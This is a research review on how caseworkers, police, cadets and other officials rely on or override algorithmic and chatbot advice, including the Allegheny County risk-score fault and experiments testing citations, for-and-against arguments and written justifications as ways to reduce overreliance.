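Citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had predicted this effect, so they used a one-sided test, which gave *p* = 0.042. The more common two-sided test gives 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they excluded participants who had not read the task properly, the gap narrowed to 9.5% versus 7% and was no longer significant on either test.

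They had also expected an algorithm to make the bias worse, because a seemingly neutral number might give people an excuse to act on a prejudice. But the name added one point when the score came from an algorithm and almost seven when it came from experts, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Earlier research supports selective adherence more strongly than this one result does. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite experiments by Green and Chen in which lay people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. They also cite Stevenson's study of court records in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants.

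The name had the opposite effect among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she was called El Amrani (*p* = 0.02).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This would explain why the reversal appeared with the experts' scores as well as the algorithm's, whereas wariness of algorithms alone would not. But the civil servants may also have wanted to look fair. They belonged to a survey panel linked to the government, and they could fairly easily have guessed the purpose of the test from seeing one Moroccan surname beside two Dutch ones. The researchers consider this plausible but less likely, although the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The scandal may well have strengthened the wish to look fair, in which case both explanations are partly right.

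A third possibility is that professional training protects civil servants from prejudice. The researchers doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Training in neutrality would also be a better explanation for equal treatment than for a reversal.

The scenario also differed slightly, though this probably explains little. All the civil servants saw a version in which the low-scoring teacher had the best written evaluation, while some of the citizens saw one in which her evaluation was mixed. Dismissing the best-reviewed teacher looks especially bad when she is also the only one with a Moroccan name, but among citizens the name had a similar effect in both versions.

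The study included no civil servants who answered before the scandal, so nobody can separate the effect of being a civil servant from the effect of answering in February 2021. The result is therefore not good evidence that officials are immune to selective adherence. The researchers also say they don't know how long any effect of the scandal lasted.

### Why this doesn't contradict the Los Angeles result

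Most people in the Dutch experiments rejected the algorithm's advice, while caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed wrong suggestions from a chatbot. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

The Dutch experiment can't measure overreliance because nobody knows which teacher would have performed worst. For the same reason, rejecting the score can't be counted as correcting an error. If the score really was 95% accurate, as the researchers told participants, many of those who rejected it may have dismissed the wrong person. They may have doubted that figure, or thought it unfair to dismiss a well-reviewed teacher because of a number.

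Also, no group saw the written evaluations without a score, so it is unclear how much the score influenced anyone. The choices suggest that it had little influence. In the first experiment, 11.5% of the participants who saw an algorithm's score dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and 11.2% dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Among civil servants who saw an algorithm's score, 4.8% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score and 6.0% dismissed this other teacher. Some people may have picked her as a compromise between the score and the evaluations. But if hardly anyone followed the score, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert could have had little effect on their choices.

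The evidence against the score was also in the same table as the score, whereas caseworkers in Los Angeles had to remember the rule that contradicted the chatbot.

Effort seems to matter in other tasks too. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

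The Dutch experiments define automation bias as the difference between how often people follow an algorithm and how often they follow a human expert. Suppose 100 caseworkers are wrongly told that clinic fares don't count, and 70 of them accept this whether it comes from a chatbot or a supervisor. The Dutch measure would show no automation bias, but 70 clients would get the wrong answer either way. The Los Angeles experiment had no human advisor, so it can't show whether caseworkers would have followed a colleague just as often.

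Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that are usually right. The classic evidence of automation bias comes from fields such as aviation, where people use reliable systems every day, and most of the Dutch participants had no such experience.

### Cadets, managers and analysts

A test of officer cadets avoids some of these problems, because its questions had right answers and participants answered before they saw any advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are future army officers rather than civil servants. Each cadet had to classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random,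 and the cadet could change their own.

Cadets switched in 6.5% of cases after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The paper's summary table gives an overall switching rate about twice as high as its text does, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact figures.)

What cadets read about the advisor's testing mattered more. They switched 8.5% of the time if they read that the advisor had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% if they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested advisor is generally sensible, but in this experiment the tested advisor was no more likely to be right. If a supplier exaggerates how well it has tested a product, the same habit could mislead an agency's staff.

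The researchers also counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, but only in the easier rounds, where participants could see the correct answer for themselves. Cadets did so in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. The AI was right in some of these trials, so the share of its wrong recommendations that people followed must have been higher.

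Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better results. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds, they were right 77% of the time. The public were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stick to their answers.

Public managers also seem to treat the two sources alike when they hire. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* (2025), by Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues, includes a survey experiment in which 538 managers each made four assessments and gave equal weight to advice from an AI and from a person. The managers may have given the AI more weight when the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring is illegal. The Dutch civil servants did nearly the opposite after their scandal. Both groups had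 discrimination in mind, but the Dutch had just seen an algorithm cause it, while the managers may have seen AI as a way to avoid it.

Field experiments can compare humans and algorithms at real work, but the content usually changes along with the source. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received their list of cases from either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. Managers and the algorithm assigned cases differently, so this drop doesn't show that analysts resented the algorithm. Analysts also had to carry out these assignments, whereas they could have rejected advice.

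The experiment by Jones and colleagues has the same problem. Its AI advisor persuaded more people than the human advisors did, but this may be because the AI argued better. The Dutch experiments are more informative on this narrow point because they kept the score identical and changed only its stated source.

### Advice that fits what an official already thinks

For police officers, whether the advice matched their own judgment mattered more than whether it was explained. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), tested 124 Dutch officers with up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose which of two locations to go to to help seal off the area. A mock AI, modeled on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one.

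The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location most would choose. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the thieves to escape by highway. The AI randomly recommended either the expected location or the other one, and gave a reason in about half the cases.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation at about 5.3 out of 7 when it matched the expected choice and 4.9 when it didn't. The gap is statistically significant but modest, and even unexpected advice scored above the middle of the scale. Adding a reason had no significant effect. With each additional point of trust, the odds of following the AI were about 1.3 times as high.

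Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow the AI when it confirms what they already thought. Their evidence about trust is stronger than their evidence about following. An officer whom the AI advised to go to the highway might have gone there anyway, and the analysis left out the one group that received no recommendation. Officers who trusted the AI could also have followed it simply because they already agreed with it.

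Trusting advice more when it matches what one knows can be reasonable, but it fails when an official's own belief is wrong. Selten and colleagues similarly argue that officers may correct a faulty system when it contradicts good judgment but won't correct one whose biases match their own.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this concern with private-sector professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen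 applicants had done.

One group decided without AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men. The third group was as likely to follow its AI as the second group was, even though the researchers had told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

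The Commission's own summaries give different impressions of this study. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that people had largely ignored the AI's advice, while the EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was fair. Both can be true, because people could have followed the fair and unfair AI equally rarely. As in the Dutch experiments, the finding that people treated two sources equally doesn't show how much either influenced them.

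In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Public officials follow different rules, so the results may not apply to a benefits office. But officials may also be unsure whether anyone will support them if they override the AI.

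Officials can also believe an algorithm's predictions without acting on them as its designers intended. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long their job seekers would remain unemployed, to get them to spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers revised their beliefs and changed how they divided their effort, but not in the way intended. A survey that measured only whether officials accept a prediction would miss this, because the caseworkers believed the predictions but still decided for themselves how to use them.

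## Do caseworkers override wrong risk scores on real cases?

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not rely only on the risk scores that a software fault had distorted. Among calls with the same middling displayed score, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. Unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, they had other evidence. It is less clear whether they noticed the errors, and they may have complied when a wrong score came with an instruction to investigate.

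### The score and the supervisor's approval

Allegheny County's hotlines record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Before deciding whether to send an investigator, a screener looks up the family in records that can hold hundreds of items about the children and adults involved, including earlier reports, use of public benefits and criminal history. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses this information into one score from 1 to 20.

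The version the county launched in August 2016 contained two models. One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a child scored 15 for a new report and 17 for removal, the screen showed 17.

Screeners were free to disregard the score unless any child's removal score was 18 or more. The tool labeled those reports "mandatory screen-in", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

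### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

After the launch, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros. Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry, and the county already has two reports about the family. If the query returns zero, the tool treats the family as new and might show a 12 instead of a 16. The screener can still read the two reports in the county's records.

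De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident as a natural experiment, since it would be unethical to show screeners wrong scores on purpose. They compared the score on the screen with a score recalculated later from corrected data. They left out calls where the screener had no decision to make, either because the law requires the county to investigate, as with sexual abuse, or because the family was already under investigation. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch.

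If screeners had relied on the score alone, calls with the same score on the screen would have had the same chance of an investigation. They did not:

| Calls with 11 to 15 on the screen | Sent for investigation | Offered services after an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score was higher | almost 60% | more than half |
| Recalculated score was the same or lower | about 30% | 15% |

The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because investigators opened a case for the family much more often (last column). Screeners also investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the calls whose recalculated scores were that low.

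Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated calls with these scores about as often as correctly scored calls. Among calls with the mandatory label, they investigated 66% overall and 57% of those that should not have had the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners were more willing to override the label when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

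That conclusion is based on only 41 reports with a wrong label, according to a later count. With so few reports, the margin of error around 57% is about 15 percentage points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### What the reanalysis changed

In 2022, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published a second paper with the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It used a regression to compare calls with the same recalculated score, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Of the 10,946 reports after the launch, the screen showed too low a score for 53%, too high a score for 24% and the right score for 22%. Most of the errors were small.

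In the new analysis, calls shown with too low a score had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as correctly scored calls with the same recalculated score. If half of the correctly scored calls led to an investigation, about 63% of the calls with too low a score would. This result is odd. Suppose two calls have a recalculated score of 15, but one screener saw a 15 and the other saw a 10. A screener who trusted the score would be less likely to investigate the second call, and one who recognized the error would treat both alike.

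Fogliato and colleagues explain this by noting that the fault did not affect calls at random. The affected calls were probably riskier than even the recalculated score indicated. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The result is therefore good evidence that screeners didn't follow low scores blindly, but it can't show how much of the error they corrected.

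The recalculated scores may also mislead because they sometimes used information that had changed since the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If investigations revealed some of those changes, a family's score could have risen because the screener sent an investigator, and the screener would seem to have foreseen the rise. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores compared with the false zeros.

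Screeners could also pass these tests by ignoring the score and judging each call on the other evidence, but the launch did change their decisions. Among calls with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 65% to 77%. Among calls with lower scores, it fell from 61% to 49%. Screeners' decisions had changed little between 2015 and early 2016, so the change probably wasn't part of an older trend.

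The rise to 77% is puzzling, because the fault had removed the mandatory label from about 69% of those high-risk calls. Screeners investigated the calls at the same rate with or without the label. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to a family's history in general.

The main sign of automation bias comes from the 41 calls with wrong labels. Their odds of being investigated were about 2.4 times those of similar, correctly scored calls, and the ones screeners investigated seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance (*p* < 0.01), and 41 calls are too few for a firm conclusion. The first paper presented these calls as evidence that screeners resisted the wrong labels, while the second treats them as a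 hint that screeners didn't. Both can be true if wrong labels influence screeners, but less than correct labels do.

It is only partly known whether overriding the tool improved decisions. The share of investigations that led to services or a reopened case rose from 25% before the launch to 33% afterwards. But these figures don't compare the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. They also leave out calls that screeners decided not to investigate, including any where they wrongly passed over a child.

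Overrides narrowed a racial disparity in investigations. After the launch, screeners investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of nine points. Choosing the same number of reports by the displayed score alone would have produced a gap of 15 points. The researchers found no sign that screeners followed the score more closely for one group than for the other. The gap was smaller because of the other evidence screeners used.

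### How teams talked about a score they disagreed with

Administrative records show what screeners decided but not why. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 video-recorded meetings in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. The score was based on records of earlier child-welfare contact and public benefits.

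The teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed what to do, and only then opened the risk score, so they had usually made a decision before they saw it. They spent about 12 minutes on each report.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score didn't favor either choice. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which would have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the teams discussed only the score.

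Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers looked for faults in the tool when its score conflicted with their view, but found no instance of a caseworker questioning a score that supported the team's decision. Caseworkers argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to particular risks such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. In one case of suspected neglect, a team decided against an investigation despite a score of 19. A caseworker said the score was too high because it left out details of how the parents were caring for the child, who did have food and soap.

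Some of this criticism was sound. The tool did not use the new report, so its score couldn't reflect that a child had just been injured or that a parent had recently stopped drinking. But caseworkers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records. Several admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know how the scores worked.

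Dismissing a score because "it only looks at history" protects a team from following a wrong score, but it can also lead the team to keep a wrong decision when the score is right. The objection is always true of the tool, so a team can use it to dismiss any score it disagrees with. And if the score matches the team's own mistake, nobody looks for a fault. Selten and colleagues had the same worry about police officers, who trusted advice more when it matched their expectations.

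A high score changed a decision in only two cases. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, but a score of 16 led one member to argue that the child's cuts needed an explanation. In the second, the child already had an open report, and a score of 20 led the team to alert the colleagues handling that report to a new allegation of sexual abuse.

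Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their test was not very sensitive. Given its standard error, a 10-point higher score could nearly double the odds of an investigation or cut them by more than half. The transcripts are better evidence, although the teams knew that researchers were recording them, and the meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced. Nobody knows which of the scores the teams dismissed were misleading.

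### A trial in which children benefited although teams didn't follow the score

A score can influence caseworkers even when they dismiss it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial with a similar tool in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. They could see the tool's score for about half of the families, chosen at random, and saw a blank screen for the rest. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

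The researchers then linked the children to hospital records across the state. They counted visits that can indicate abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report, and combined six kinds of visit into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0 (by definition) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions with an injury, per child | 0.17 | 21% lower | 0.068 |
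| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions, per child | 0.54 | 13% lower | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | 60% lower | 0.004 |

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The fall in injuries is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst 1%. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar results. The trial found no clear effect on new reports or on removals from home, though it was too small to detect even quite large effects on removals.

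Grimon and Mills found that showing teams the risk score did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and their choices were almost unrelated to it. Yet they seem to have chosen better when they could see it. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm (0.06 standard deviations, *p* < 0.1), and investigations found an injury in about 11% of cases, compared with 6% without the score.

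One possible explanation is that the score, which summarized the family's past, left teams more time to ask what had changed. When teams had the score, their notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to include words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those in which the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

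A child with a high risk score may gain little from another investigation. Of the children who scored 20, the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the past year. A team that declines to investigate such a child could therefore be using the score sensibly, which makes it hard to count overrides as right or wrong.

The trial included no deliberately wrong scores. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that the scores helped simply by reminding the team to think about each family's history. If so, a somewhat inaccurate score might have helped nearly as much.

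Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This comparison relies on modeling, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for any group of families. The trial also belongs to a research program led partly by Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped develop the tool, although Grimon and Mills used hospital data that the tool's developers didn't have.

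Staff in Northampton County acted more directly on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial there with 4,752 children's cases, in which supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

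A score's influence may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western US county where morning teams could see a score and afternoon teams could not. They conclude that the score led to fewer investigations of low-risk reports, mostly in the early months. Staff consulted the score more often over time, even as its effect shrank. The evidence is weak because the researchers couldn't reliably tell morning from afternoon meetings before the tool's launch, so the two sets of teams may already have decided differently.

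### Why screeners seem to have coped better than chatbot users

In Los Angeles, a wrong suggestion roughly halved a caseworker's chance of answering correctly. There is no comparable figure for Allegheny, because nobody knows how the same screeners would have handled the same calls with the right score or with no score. But the Allegheny screeners clearly relied more on their own judgment than the Los Angeles caseworkers did, and there are several possible reasons.

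Discussion with colleagues is not the main reason caseworkers override wrong scores. The Colorado teams made decisions together, but in Allegheny one screener normally decided, and only some decisions needed a supervisor's approval. In Douglas County, colleagues helped each other explain scores away, but in the physical abuse case one of them persuaded the others to reconsider.

Experience is a more plausible reason, but the evidence for it is thin. Many Allegheny screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well, but didn't have the data to answer. Experienced screeners didn't ignore the tool, since the decisions of those who had handled at least 500 cases both before and after the launch also moved closer to its scores. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019)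 examined 11 screeners with many cases in both periods and found that the tool hadn't made their results significantly more consistent with one another. Experienced staff may have kept their own habits, or the evaluation may have been too small to detect a change. In Los Angeles, years of experience didn't predict better scores on the test.

Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that they weren't mainly reacting to scores that looked odd, such as a 2 for a family with a long history of neglect. If they had been, they should have caught the large errors and missed the moderate ones. Screeners seem to have worked around the errors without identifying the cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have discovered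 the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

Some of the screeners' apparent success comes from the fact that many of the errors were small. Many wrong scores were only slightly off, such as a 14 that should have been a 15, and were still useful as advice. By contrast, a chatbot's answer that clinic fares don't count is completely wrong if they do.

A score also leaves more of the work to the person. The screener still has to decide whether to investigate, whereas the chatbot in Los Angeles gave an answer and an argument for it. The mandatory label is the closest thing in Allegheny to a ready answer, and Fogliato and colleagues found their hint of automation bias in cases with wrong labels. However, screeners also had to go to a supervisor to override a label, and that extra effort may have influenced them more than the label's wording. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan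 studied, the screen showed a color next to the score. Investigations increased when the color changed from orange to red, but not at the three lower boundaries between risk categories, and at one of them they fell. This gives only slight support to the idea that screeners follow advice more when it is closer to a ready answer.

The best-supported explanation is that screeners had information independent of the score. They heard the allegation, which the score didn't take into account, and could read the correct records even when the tool had counted them as zero. In Colorado, too, teams usually cited the new report to justify disagreeing with a score. The Los Angeles caseworkers' only independent information was their memory of the rules.

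Access to contrary evidence doesn't always lead people to reject wrong advice. Skitka's students had accurate gauges but still followed most of their aid's wrong directives. Screeners, unlike the students, have to listen to the caller and look into the family's history whatever the score. A caseworker using a chatbot may have no reason to open the policy manual unless she already doubts the answer.

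## What helps people catch wrong advice?

In experiments, two methods reduced the harm from wrong advice without clearly worsening decisions when the advice was right. One shows people the arguments for and against each possible answer, and the other requires them to write down why they accept or reject a suggestion. The participants were university students and people recruited online, not benefit staff. Benefit advisers already use other safeguards, such as quotations from the rules and review by a supervisor, but trials didn't measure how many wrong suggestions these stopped.

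### Less trust or better discernment

A remedy that reduces overreliance only by making people trust the assistant less will also make them reject more of its right suggestions. Ruth, the hypothetical caseworker, follows 80% of her chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot is right 80 times out of 100, but she can't tell which suggestions are wrong. Suppose a warning makes her follow only 60% of both right and wrong suggestions, while a better tool helps her tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

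| | No remedy | Warning | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed, out of 80 | 64 | 48 | 72 |
| Right suggestions rejected (underreliance) | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong suggestions followed (overreliance) | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Most correct answers possible | 68 | 56 | 84 |

The warning stops four wrong suggestions but costs Ruth 16 right ones. The better tool reduces both kinds of mistake.

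Lowering people's trust in chatbots does more harm as chatbots become more accurate. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a remedy that lowers trust in all its suggestions equally will lead people to reject 19 correct suggestions for every incorrect one. Caseworkers in Los Angeles already rejected many correct suggestions from the most accurate chatbots, a pattern called the "underreliance plateau".

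Remedies can also fail by increasing trust in both right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The extra information increased the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it also increased the share of wrong advice they followed from 56.2% to 64.6%. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, hardly changed.

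People with the fuller display still made more correct decisions, because most of the advice was right. If they had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display would have made their decisions worse.

### Citations and quotations

Citations should make a suggestion quicker to check. Nava's chatbot follows each plain-language answer with word-for-word quotations from official documents. Nava Labs' *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* explains that the language model lists the documents and paragraph numbers it used, and the software then copies the quotations from the source. This makes invented quotations unlikely, but the model can still choose the wrong paragraph or misinterpret the right one.

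Gosciak and colleagues suggest verbatim quotations because these can lead caseworkers to the right answer, rather than only making them doubt a wrong one, as warnings do. But caseworkers need the time and motivation to read them. The Los Angeles team is studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate but has not yet published results.

Evidence from other fields suggests that links to sources can help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, according to a summary in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026).

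Explanations without sources may not protect people from wrong advice, even if they know the subject. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled both tutors and online workers, whether the AI gave only a label, added its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. When the AI gave only a label, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions it got wrong, and online workers on 75.5%.

In November 2026, Law and colleagues reported a test of citations that can also point out errors. They recruited 90 people online whose work involved data analysis and showed them ten chatbot statements about visitors to an online shop. Four of the statements were wrong. One group saw only the statements, a second also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw a panel that showed the steps of each calculation and marked errors in red. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to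 3 (very accurate).

| Average rating | Statement only | With code | With citation panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The citation panel's result is less impressive because the tool had already identified the errors. If an agency's software could reliably identify errors, it could correct the chatbot's answers before caseworkers saw them.

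The results from the group with the code are better evidence of how ordinary citations might work, because nothing in the code marked the errors. These participants rated right statements higher and wrong ones lower than the group with no explanation did, although 16 of the 30 were beginners at coding or had never done any. But the researchers asked everyone to judge the accuracy of each statement, which a caseworker with a client waiting might not stop to do. The experiment also didn't test whether people made better decisions.

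Citations may also reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues designed an experiment around the idea that people trust answers with citations more, and check the citations when they trust an answer less. If so, caseworkers who believe a wrong answer are the least likely to open the link. This fits the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which people who trusted chatbots more checked less.

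Citations don't have to slow people down overall. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students reviewed requests for court judgments against debtors. Students with an assistant that quoted the case files were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it. These gains came from the assistant as a whole, so the quotations may have contributed little to them.

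### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score is meant to help a caseworker identify doubtful suggestions, but it can improve her decisions only if she can find a better answer. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 mistakes and marks 12 of them as uncertain. If the caseworker knows the correct rule in three of those 12 cases, the scores can help her correct only three answers unless she looks up the others. Gosciak and colleagues warn that confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and the model make similar mistakes.

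They also suggest telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is overall. This could help those who underrate it, but not Ruth, who already knows her chatbot is right 80% of the time and still can't tell which suggestions to reject.

General warnings are easy to give but seem to have little effect. BIT (2024), a British behavioral research organization, surveyed people in November 2023 after some of them had used a chatbot. Between 53% and 59% of chatbot users agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 46% of non-users. Telling users about the risks of AI didn't change their trust. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the warning made anyone check an answer.

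Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings are effective, and that warnings might lower trust in accurate suggestions. A warning that did work might therefore have the same drawback as Ruth's.

### The case for and against each answer

An assistant can also give the arguments for and against several answers without recommending one. For example, it might say that the clinic fares could be deductible because transportation to treatment counts as a medical expense, or not deductible because the deduction is only for people who are elderly or disabled. The caseworker would then have a reason to check the client's age.

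*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 450 people in Germany, recruited online. Participants looked through a simulated social media feed, reported illegal posts and chose which legal provision each post violated. One group had no AI. A second saw one provision already highlighted, with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

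| | One suggestion | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw both sides were correct 28 percentage points more often. When the AI was right, they were correct 4.7 points less often. That second difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the two designs work equally well in that case.

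If both differences are accurate, showing both sides leads to more correct answers than showing one suggestion when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If the AI is right 76% of the time, as Nava's chatbot was in free text, people would be correct about 80% of the time with both sides and 77% with one suggestion. If the AI is right 95% of the time, one suggestion would be slightly better. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing both sides, the slower design, selectively, for instance when the AI is unsure or the stakes are high.

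The improvement was greatest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one, such as incitement instead of hate speech. This is promising for work on benefit claims, where a wrong answer is often a real rule that applies to someone else.

It is unclear how much the arguments themselves helped. The single-suggestion version highlighted the wrong provision in advance, while the for-and-against version highlighted nothing. Some of the improvement may have come from not highlighting an answer, which would be a much simpler change. The for-and-against version also gave the wrong provision stronger arguments than the other provisions, some of which had only placeholder text. Participants who saw both sides didn't write better explanations for their reports.

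### Written reasons

Making people justify each decision should slow them down and prompt them to compare the suggestion with what they know. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to it, four of them flawed on the researchers' instructions. One flawed suggestion, for example, cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

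The main comparison covered 129 students. All of them accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to give a brief written reason.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

When students had to give reasons, the gap between their acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions rose from 16 to 45 points, so they became more discerning, not just more suspicious. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Every student had seen a notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes, but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

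Among students who didn't simply accept every suggestion, requiring written reasons raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to about five, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion.

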